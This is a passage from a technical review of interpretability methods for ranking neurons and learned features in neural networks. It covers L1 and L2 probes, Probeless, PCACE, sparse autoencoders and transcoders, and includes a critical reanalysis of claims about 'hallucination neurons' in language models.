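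The elastic net drops the weakest neuron but dilutes the copies' weights almost as much as L2 does. Under L1, one copy may get the full 0.95 and rank first while the other two tie with useless neurons at zero. Summing the weights within clusters of correlated neurons would correct the dilution if the researcher could find the right clusters.

### The original claim about hallucination neurons

Researchers using sparse probes have reported finding neurons for particular behaviours. For example, *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen et al., 2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a language model's MLP neurons can predict whether its answer is a hallucination (plausible but false). This claim has been checked unusually thoroughly.

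They asked each model questions from the TriviaQA dataset, repeating each question ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without admitting ignorance. A second language model marked the words that contained the answer. For each neuron, they divided the length of the vector it adds to the MLP block's output by the length of the whole output, and averaged this ratio over the answer tokens. They then trained an L1 probe to distinguish the answer tokens of hallucinated responses from everything else. They called the neurons with positive weights "H-neurons".

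On new TriviaQA questions, probes restricted to these neurons were 70% to 84% accurate in six models, compared with 56% to 68% for probes on the same number of random neurons. Without retraining, they were also more accurate than the random-neuron probes on general web questions (NQ-Open) and biomedical questions (BioASQ). On questions about things that don't exist, they were more accurate in five of the six models. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where their accuracy was 43.1%, below both the random-neuron probes' 50.6% and a coin toss. This result does not fit well with the paper's description of the performance as consistent.

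Gao and colleagues also multiplied the selected neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, abandon correct answers when challenged and obey harmful instructions, although some of these rates dipped at intermediate factors. They interpret these behaviors as a general tendency to comply. Probes trained on the chat models also worked on their base models, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons acquire their role in pre-training.

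### Stand-ins for the selected neurons

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant, MedGemma 4B, and also tested whether other neurons would work in place of the selected ones. They started with 2,000 questions from each of three datasets and trained a separate probe on each dataset. The probes selected between two and ten neurons out of 348,160.

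The table gives the results for Gemma. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance. For the resampling test, the researchers refitted the probe on five random resamples of the training data. They used the Jaccard index to measure how similar the selected sets of neurons were. This is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either.

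| Dataset | Neurons selected | AUROC | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Jaccard index between resamples | Also in an L2 top list of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 0.820 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 (10%) |
| BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 (25%) |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a partner outside the selection with an absolute correlation above 0.7. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the L1 probe overwhelmingly picks representatives of correlated clusters, but they don't say how many randomly chosen neurons have such a partner. With 348,160 candidates, perhaps most do, so the figure can't show that the probe favours correlated neurons. Part of the correlation may also arise because the scores of all neurons in a layer share the same denominator. And at a correlation of 0.7, one neuron accounts for only 49% of the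 other's variance, so a partner isn't necessarily a substitute.

The resampling results gave a Jaccard index of 0.47, which means that two selections of ten neurons each would share about six. If each selected neuron had one perfect copy and every refit chose between the two at random, the selections would share five neurons on average, for an index of about 0.33. So the chosen neurons often seem to have some advantage over their partners. Even high stability wouldn't prove that the chosen neurons are unique, because a solver that always considers the neurons in the same order would keep choosing the same copy.

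Only 3 of the 22 neurons also appeared in the L2 top lists, so changing only the penalty replaced almost the entire list. Dilution could easily explain this, since L2 spreads weight across the whole of a large cluster that L1 represents with one neuron. The numbers are small, but of the three diagnostics, this one is the strongest evidence against the idea that probe weights identify particular neurons.

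### Selections that share no neurons

A comparison across datasets gives more direct evidence that groups with no neurons in common carry some of the same information about whether an answer is false. In Gemma, the TriviaQA selection shared four neurons with the BioASQ selection and one with the NQ-Open selection. The BioASQ and NQ-Open selections shared none, yet the BioASQ probe achieved an AUROC of 0.646 on NQ-Open, and the NQ-Open probe achieved 0.809 on BioASQ.

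An overlap of four neurons is still far more than chance would produce. One neuron in layer 16 appeared in Gemma's selections for TriviaQA and BioASQ and in MedGemma's selection for BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues suggest ablating it on its own, which they didn't do. Since MedGemma is a fine-tuned relative of Gemma, the recurrence doesn't show that the same neuron would emerge in an independently trained network.

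Probes transfer much less well between more distant subjects. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested six domains, including law, finance, moral reasoning and vulnerabilities in computer code, on five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC fell from 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 on a different one. The drop was smaller in Gemma, from 0.83 within a dataset to 0.73 across datasets, but all three of those datasets consisted of factual questions.

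Vaddi and Vaddi infer that each domain has its own hallucination neurons. A probe's arbitrary choice between correlated neurons could contribute to the same result. Two neurons that are correlated on trivia questions may behave quite differently on legal ones, so a probe that chose the wrong one would lose its signal on legal questions, even if the other still had it.

### What the causal tests leave standing

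Cavus and colleagues also switched off the selected neurons, doubled their activations, and intervened on random neurons from the same layers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in runs with 500 questions and five random seeds.

| Model and questions | Unmodified | Selected neurons off | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
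| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

Their significance test compares switching off the selected neurons with leaving the model unmodified, not with switching off random neurons, so it doesn't support their claim that the effects are statistically significant beyond the random baseline. In Gemma, accuracy fell by 2.4 points with the selected neurons off and by 1.4 with random ones off, and nobody has tested whether the one-point difference is more than noise. In MedGemma, switching off random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as switching off the selected ones, and in the opposite direction.

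Accuracy is also hard to interpret here. The model answered fewer questions correctly without its hallucination neurons, though one might expect it to answer more. This could still fit the idea that these neurons promote compliance, because a less compliant model might decline to answer more often, and refusals count as errors. Removing the neurons may equally have caused slight general damage, which Cavus and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out. They didn't repeat the tests on false premises or harmful instructions, so the evidence that these neurons promote compliance still comes from the original experiments.

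The claim about detection holds up. Cavus and colleagues report exceeding the original performance on two datasets, but they compare AUROC above chance with a difference in accuracy between selected and random neurons. They also attribute the original figures to a different model family, although the figures match those for Gemma-3-4B. For probes trained on TriviaQA, the new accuracies are 71% on TriviaQA, 78% on BioASQ and 65% on NQ-Open, compared with 77%, 71% and 71% originally. This is a reasonable replication with far fewer neurons (9 instead of about 35), but not a clear improvement.

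A handful of neurons can help predict when a model of this kind will give a false answer to a factual question. The evidence doesn't support calling them *the* hallucination neurons, because other neurons carry much of the same predictive information, and the causal effect of this handful is barely distinguishable from that of a random handful.

### Greedy selection, class means and PCACE

Other rankings handle copies differently. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) compared a linear probe with two alternatives on multilingual language models. Like Dalvi and colleagues, they use "neurons" to mean the coordinates of a layer's output vector. These models have 768 per layer.

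The first alternative, from Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, fits a multivariate Gaussian distribution to the activations. Dropping neurons from such a distribution leaves another Gaussian, so one fit provides a classifier for every subset of neurons. The method picks the neuron that best predicts the label on its own, then repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves the prediction. An exact copy of a chosen neuron adds nothing, so it ranks below every neuron that adds new information. The ranking is therefore good for assembling a small informative set but poor for finding every neuron that carries a signal. The greedy search can also miss two neurons that are informative only together, because neither improves the prediction on its own.

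The second alternative, which Antverg and Belinkov call Probeless, trains no classifier. If qᵢ(z) is neuron i's average activation on words with label z, its score is

rᵢ = Σ |qᵢ(z) − qᵢ(z′)|, summed over pairs of labels.

For a label with two values, such as singular and plural, a neuron's score is the difference between its average activations for the two values. Each neuron is scored independently, so ten copies of the best neuron would take the top ten places. An L2 probe with a very strong penalty produces almost the same ranking in this case because its weights become proportional to these differences, which is why a stronger penalty reduces dilution.

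Of the 100 neurons that Probeless ranked highest for grammatical number in Spanish, 70 were also in its top 100 for French, compared with 13 expected by chance. Greedy selection rarely showed such agreement between languages. Antverg and Belinkov suggest this may be a weakness. One cause could be that greedy selection chooses arbitrarily between duplicate neurons.

*PCACE* (Casacuberta, Suel and Flaxman, 2021) also scores neurons separately, in this case the filters of an image network, each of which produces a map of activations across an image. The method compresses each map with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of values that vary most. It then uses Alternating Conditional Expectation, an algorithm from 1985, to search for nonlinear transformations of the compressed values and of the class score that maximize the correlation between them. That correlation is the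 filter's score, so the score can reflect relationships that a linear correlation would miss.

Casacuberta and colleagues ranked the filters in ResNet-18's first convolutional layer for pictures of Egyptian cats. A filter that consistently responded to the object next to the cat ranked second, while one that focused on the cat ranked last. In a network that predicts air pollution from street photographs, the second-ranked filter detected trees. Such filters may be responding only to things that accompany the class. They leave pruning tests, correlations between neurons and the scoring of groups to future work. Their method currently ranks a filter and its copy equally and doesn't show that they overlap.

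### How far six methods agreed

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared six rankings: the three penalised probes, greedy Gaussian selection, Probeless, and IoU. IoU measures the overlap between the words on which a neuron's activation exceeds a threshold and the words that have the property. The study applied all six to three language models, using grammatical and semantic labels, and compared the top 10 to 50 neurons in a layer.

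A new measure was needed because the usual one, training a classifier on the selected neurons, hardly distinguishes good selections from bad ones. In BERT, classifiers for parts of speech were 81% accurate with 30 random neurons and 92% with 100, compared with 98% for the best selection of 100. Information about parts of speech is so widespread that almost any sizeable group of neurons contains most of it.

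Fan and colleagues therefore treated the methods as voters and measured how often they chose the same neurons. They mainly report that the best methods share more than 60% of their top neurons, but this holds only for certain pairs. In BERT, Probeless overlapped with the elastic net by up to 66% and with L1 by up to 55%, and the elastic net overlapped with L1 by up to 64%. L2 shared at most 29% with the other penalised probes. IoU and Probeless shared at most 30%, although both work directly from activations, and Gaussian selection overlapped little with any other method. Random selections overlapped by less than 3%.

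The overlap between L1 and the elastic net is unsurprising, since the elastic net penalty includes the L1 penalty. The overlap between Probeless and the elastic net is more informative because their calculations are so different. Even so, agreement doesn't prove that a ranking is correct. Fan and colleagues warn that methods that behave similarly can outvote a better one. Two methods can also choose entirely different neurons and both be right about the information those neurons carry, if the layer contains near-copies of the same neurons.

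Agreement fell most for the L1 and elastic-net probes in the last layer. For parts of speech, the table gives each method's overlap with a combined ranking from all the methods, first in layer 6 and then in layer 12.

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.545, 0.395 | 0.453, 0.350 | 0.471, 0.267 |
| Elastic net | 0.544, 0.391 | 0.495, 0.380 | 0.531, 0.373 |
| L2 | 0.405, 0.360 | 0.491, 0.510 | 0.446, 0.455 |
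| Probeless | 0.550, 0.515 | 0.589, 0.580 | 0.590, 0.497 |

Fan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to highly correlated neurons in the last layer. This would explain why L1 does worse there, since it picks one neuron from each correlated group, and why L2 still does well in RoBERTa and XLM-R, since it keeps the whole group. The explanation fits BERT less well, because L2 also declined there. They present the correlation as a fact in their introduction but only as a hypothesis in their results, and they infer it from the pattern of agreement between methods rather than from measured correlations. Last layers may differ in other ways that affect the methods unequally.

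### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

Correlation can also be a sign that a neuron is important. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, reasoned that if separately trained networks develop a similar neuron, it probably does something useful. They trained 18 recurrent networks, three for each of five translation tasks from English and three that reproduced English. The three networks for each task learned from different sentences. Each network had 500 neurons in the layer they studied.

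Their simplest score is a neuron's highest absolute correlation with any neuron in any other network. A stricter version finds the neuron's highest absolute correlation within each other network and takes the lowest of these values, so a neuron scores highly only if every other network has a neuron that correlates strongly with it. A third score measures how well a linear regression on all the neurons of another network predicts the neuron, so it can capture a signal that the other network spreads over many neurons.

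All three rankings identified neurons that mattered as a group. In an English–Spanish network, setting the top 50 neurons to zero lowered BLEU, a 100-point measure of similarity to human translations, by 15 to 20 points. Zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3 points. Random neurons would be a more convincing comparison than the bottom 50, which may include neurons that barely respond to anything and so correlate with nothing.

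Many of the top neurons tracked simple facts about the input. One neuron ranked first or second on both scores based on pairs of neurons, and a word's position in the sentence explained 92% of its variance. The identity of the word explained 94% of another neuron's variance. The top neurons tended to track position when ranked by the scores based on pairs, and word identity when ranked by regression. Bau and colleagues conclude that networks can represent position in a few neurons but spread word identity over many.

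They also tested whether changing particular neurons would change the translation as intended. They chose neurons that predicted the desired grammatical property, not those with the highest cross-model scores. Changing one neuron turned past tense into present in 67% of cases and present into past in 49%. Even with five neurons, they could change grammatical number in only 37% of cases and gender in only 21%. They suspect that number and gender are distributed across more neurons than tense, so the original value would still be encoded in neurons they hadn't changed.

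If a neuron has a counterpart in another network, any copy of it in its own network matches that counterpart too, and these scores rank both highly. This helps find every neuron involved in a function, but finding a neuron in several networks doesn't show that each copy is necessary or that the network uses it. For example, separately trained networks might all encode a word's position just because it is easy to compute from the input.

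### Information that a probe can read but the network ignores

Because a probe is a new classifier, it may rely on neurons that the network's later layers don't use. Suppose two neurons have identical activations, but one has outgoing weights of zero. Both give the probe the same information, so an L1 probe may put all the weight on the unused neuron, even though removing it wouldn't change the network's output. If the two neurons are only correlated, the unused one may even be the better predictor, and the probe would be correct to give it a high weight.

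Antverg and Belinkov tested this difference between encoded and used information. They first showed that high accuracy can come from the probe rather than the ranking. In some of their tests, the Gaussian classifier did better with neurons in random order, or even with the supposedly worst neurons first, than the linear classifier did with its own best neurons. The Gaussian classifier was also better at learning arbitrary labels the researchers had assigned to individual words, which suggests it partly memorised the vocabulary.

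They then changed neurons inside multilingual BERT and examined the words it predicted. In most tests, they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without causing more errors. When errors appeared, they were mostly common words or punctuation, not the same word in another tense or gender.

Moving the neurons towards the average for a different label worked much better than zeroing them. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons from the masculine average towards the feminine one, or the reverse, made the model predict the same word with a different gender in 37% of cases. It caused errors of some kind in 49%. Zeroing the same 50 neurons caused errors in 1% of cases and never produced the intended change of gender. This may be because the remaining neurons with the same signal can still convey it after zeroing, whereas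 a large shift in the opposite direction can outweigh them.

Probeless usually changed more words in the intended way than either probe-based ranking, while using fewer neurons. The Gaussian ranking was generally the weakest, although its classifier had often been the most accurate. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless is better at finding the neurons that the model uses.

The experiment's design favours Probeless, however, because it shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between its class averages, which is the quantity Probeless ranks by. Its top neurons therefore receive the largest shifts, up to eight times that difference for the neuron ranked first. A fairer test would shift each group by the same total amount. The experiment still shows that the best neurons for reading a property with a probe are not necessarily the best ones for changing it.

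## Scoring directions or learned features instead of neurons

When several neurons carry one signal, researchers can score the signal instead of dividing its importance among the neurons. They treat the signal as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activations across a layer's neurons. Ablating a direction removes that pattern from all the neurons at once. The score therefore doesn't depend on how many copies of a neuron the network has, but choosing the directions is the hard part of this approach.

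### Rotating two correlated neurons

In the earlier linear readout, two neurons with a correlation of 0.95 each had a variance of 1 and a weight of 1. Their separate scores depended on whether the other weights could adjust, and removing both raised the squared error by 3.9. We can describe the same activations by their sum and difference:

s = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and t = (a₁ − a₂)/√2.

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The covariance of s and t is half the difference between the neurons' variances. The variances are equal here, so s and t are uncorrelated. The variance of s is 1.95 and the variance of t is 0.05. Since the readout equals √2 × s, removing s raises the error by 2 × 1.95 = 3.9, and removing t has no effect. Refitting changes neither score, because a linear readout can't predict any of s from t.

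Principal component analysis does the same for a whole layer, finding uncorrelated directions and ordering them by variance. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* applied it to AlexNet, an early image classifier. In one layer, 42 components accounted for 80% of the variance in activations, while it took 2,782 neurons to account for the same share. People also found the top components easier to interpret than the top neurons. In most layers, removing the components with the highest variance reduced accuracy more than removing the neurons with the highest variance. This comparison favours the components, because the top components together always contain at least as much variance as any equal number of neurons.

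Uncorrelated directions can still be interchangeable. In the next example, both neurons are 0 on half of all inputs, and the other four pairs of values are equally common on the rest. This time s is half the sum and t is half the difference, and the later layers compute min(1, |s| + |t|).

| a₁ | a₂ | s | t | Intact output | s removed | t removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
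| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −2 | −4 | −3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −4 | −2 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two neurons have a correlation of 0.8, while s and t have a correlation of exactly 0. Yet removing s or t alone does no damage, while removing both does, just as with the neurons in network B. Rotating the axes removed the correlation, but the redundancy remains because it comes from the later layers.

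### How a sparse autoencoder learns and scores features

Principal component analysis gives at most one direction per neuron. Many researchers think that language models represent more concepts than they have neurons, which can work if only a few concepts are active at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) therefore learns a larger set of directions, called features. It takes a layer's activation vector h and computes an activation for each feature k:

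fₖ = ReLU(eₖ · (h − b) + cₖ).

It then reconstructs the vector as ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ. Training adjusts the encoder vectors e, the decoder vectors d and the constants to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + … + fₘ),

usually with each decoder vector kept at length 1. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, so most features are at zero on any given input.

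Ablating a feature means subtracting fₖdₖ from h and rerunning the later layers. The gradient estimate of the resulting drop in the output is fₖ(dₖ · g), where g is the gradient of the output with respect to h. All features in the layer share the same g, so one backward pass is enough to score them all, as in attribution patching.

In network B, with both activations at 1, a feature that points equally along the two neurons has an activation of √2. Ablating this feature sets both neurons to 0 and lowers the output from 1 to 0, an effect that ablating either neuron alone misses. The gradient estimate is still zero, because small changes to the activations in any direction leave the output unchanged.

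An SAE trained on a single MLP layer can't merge copies in different layers, such as the six "an" neurons. An SAE trained on the transformer's running vector could merge them if they all write in a similar direction.

The main argument for learned features has been that people can understand them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* compared 100 random SAE features with 100 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. A second model wrote an explanation of each unit and then used it to predict the unit's activations on new text. On average, the predictions were significantly better for the features. When researchers inspected 50 of each by hand, the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. An importance score is more useful when the feature has a clear explanation, though having one doesn't make the feature important to the network.

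### Reconstruction error and near-duplicates

The reconstruction is never perfect, and the part it misses belongs to no feature. Replacing h with the reconstruction ĥ therefore changes the model's behaviour before any ablation. The usual solution is to add the error, h − ĥ, back in and score it as an extra component. The model's output before ablation then stays exactly the same, but a high score for the error means only that something important is missing from the features.

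Training an SAE can also split one concept into several features. If ten features each respond to a different tenth of the inputs that contain the concept, removing any one of them does about a tenth of the average damage that removing a single feature for the whole concept would do. The network may still use a single direction for the concept, in which case the low scores come from the SAE and not from redundancy in the network.

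Some features are near-copies of neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studied transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input. In a transcoder with 262,000 features for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, most neurons that matched any feature matched two or three. Usually one feature matched the neuron's positive activations and another its negative ones, but sometimes there was a second copy.

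### Absorption and hedging

Absorption occurs when one concept always accompanies another. Suppose an SAE has features for "animal" and "dog", and every dog word is also an animal word. The two concepts have perpendicular directions p and q of length 1, so h = p + q on a dog word. If each feature represents one concept, both have activation 1, for a sum of 2.

The SAE can lower this sum without losing accuracy. If the dog feature's decoder vector points along p + q, this feature alone reconstructs the word with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The animal feature's encoder vector becomes p − q, which gives 0 on dog words and 1 on other animals. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves more generally that, for a pair of nested concepts, reconstruction stays perfect at every degree of absorption and, if the narrower concept sometimes occurs, the sparsity penalty falls as absorption increases.

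Absorption assigns importance to the wrong feature. Suppose the later layers use only the animal direction, and half of all animal words are dog words. With one feature per concept, ablating the animal feature lowers the output by 1 on every animal word, and ablating the dog feature does nothing. After absorption, ablating either feature lowers the output by an average of 0.5 across animal words. The dog feature is assigned half the importance even though the later layers don't use the dog direction.

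An SAE with too few features can also merge correlated concepts. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this hedging and trace it to the reconstruction term in the SAE's loss. They studied hedging in toy models and in SAEs trained on language models, and found it was worse in narrower SAEs. They consider it almost certain that SAEs for language models have fewer features than there are concepts and that some of those concepts are correlated.

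A small example shows how correlation can mix two directions in one SAE feature. Suppose directions p and q are each present on half of all inputs, with q present on 80% of the inputs that contain p and 20% of the rest. Their correlation is 0.6. The SAE has one feature, which has an activation of 1 whenever p is present. If its decoder vector is p, the lowest possible mean squared error is 0.25. If the vector is p + 0.6q, the error falls to 0.16, so training mixes some of q into the feature. Without the correlation, the best vector would be p alone.

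If the later layers use only q, ablating this feature lowers the output by 0.6 whenever p is present. A researcher who labelled the feature "p" would wrongly conclude that the network uses p. Making the SAE wider should reduce hedging, but it also lets the SAE learn narrow features that absorb broader ones.

### Training the same dictionary twice

A ranking of features is hard to trust if a second training run produces different features. To test whether features recur, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting weights within each pair. They counted a feature as recurring if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a feature in the other transcoder. They used the same threshold to decide whether a feature matched a single neuron.

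| Features in the transcoder | Recurring features | Recurring features that match a neuron | Share of all activations from recurring features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

About 30% of features recurred in the narrowest transcoder but only about 2% in the widest. At every width except the largest, most recurring features matched a neuron. The features that don't recur may still contain the same information, arranged differently, much as two L1 probes can select different neurons from one correlated group.

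Another of their experiments supports this. When training started from the directions of neurons instead of random ones, the share of features with an encoder similar to a neuron's (a cosine above 0.5) rose from 11% to 92%, while the loss ended up the same. Two dictionaries with the same loss can therefore give a researcher quite different features to rank.

These results come from transcoders that keep only the 64 most active features on each token. Their non-neuron features often stayed close to their random starting directions. With another training method, most active features moved well away from their starting directions, and a substantial number of non-neuron features recurred. The instability therefore comes partly from the training method.

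### The 2026 case for ordinary neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) disputes earlier comparisons suggesting that a circuit, the set of components behind a behaviour, needs far fewer SAE features than neurons. It argues that those comparisons used a weak scoring method and the wrong neurons. They treated the coordinates of the MLP block's output vector as neurons, instead of the block's hidden units.

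They tested Llama-3.1-8B on four kinds of sentence in which the verb must agree with its subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars" followed by "have" or "has". In two of the others, a relative clause contained the verb or separated it from the subject. For each kind, they scored components on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones and tested them on 40 new pairs. They used two measures, both based on the logit difference between the two verb forms:

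- **Faithfulness** is the share of the difference that remains when they mean-ablate everything outside the circuit. It should be close to 1.
- **Completeness** is the share that remains when they mean-ablate the circuit itself. It should be close to 0.

At similar scores, circuits of hidden units were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. When Arora and colleagues chose the components with integrated gradients, SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than hidden units did. RelP closed the gap, and about 200 hidden units had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The SAE circuits could also include the reconstruction error as a component, so they could recover information that no feature contained.

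This is good evidence about the size of circuits on simple grammatical tasks. Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 high-scoring ones and sorted them into six clusters, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a cluster's activations changed the model's top answer for every cluster except "state". The "state" neurons may matter little, or other neurons may be able to replace them.

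Tigges and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. According to Shilov and colleagues, the paper presents evidence of sparse computation by neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, along with short descriptions that predict when a neuron is strongly active. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks on each token. Herbst, Wermter and Lee found in *The Expert Strikes Back* that neurons in such models respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in ordinary transformers.

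Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced MLP blocks with versions that kept only the most active neurons and applied a trained linear correction. The model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's, measured by KL divergence, than they did with transcoders, although the reconstruction error was much higher. A feature can therefore improve reconstruction without mattering much to the model's predictions. They also found that neurons were as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but clearly harder over the full range of activations.

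Learned features matched specific two-word phrases much better than neurons did. For 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the phrase itself on the text that activated it most, compared with almost none for neurons. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each also responded to unrelated things, while transcoder features combined two to four neurons into a cleaner signal for the colour. Researchers proposed scoring directions for cases like this, though Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such features.

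### Whether either side tested interchangeability

The main experiments in these comparisons don't test whether the units can replace one another. Arora and colleagues' completeness measure comes closest. If neurons outside the circuit could produce the preference for the right verb on their own, that preference would survive the circuit's removal. Completeness near zero rules this out, but it doesn't show whether neurons within the circuit are redundant. A circuit of 200 neurons could contain 20 copies of the same neuron and still get perfect scores on both measures.

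Shabalin and Piotrowski also ablated a group, removing the contributions of transcoder features that matched known addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. This shows that the group matters, but not whether any of its features could be removed without lowering accuracy.

Two studies outside these comparisons ran direct tests by removing units in combination. Shilov and colleagues ablated every subset of the "an" group of neurons. The Geneformer study removed learned features in pairs and triples, but its evidence of redundancy is doubtful. Neither study compared neurons with learned features on the same task.

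Shilov and colleagues expect that some of their groups repeatedly reinforce one or two shared directions across layers. If the "an" neurons do this, removing the shared direction from the running vector after layer 14 should do about as much damage as removing all six neurons. The direction's score would then reflect the signal that ablating one neuron at a time misses.
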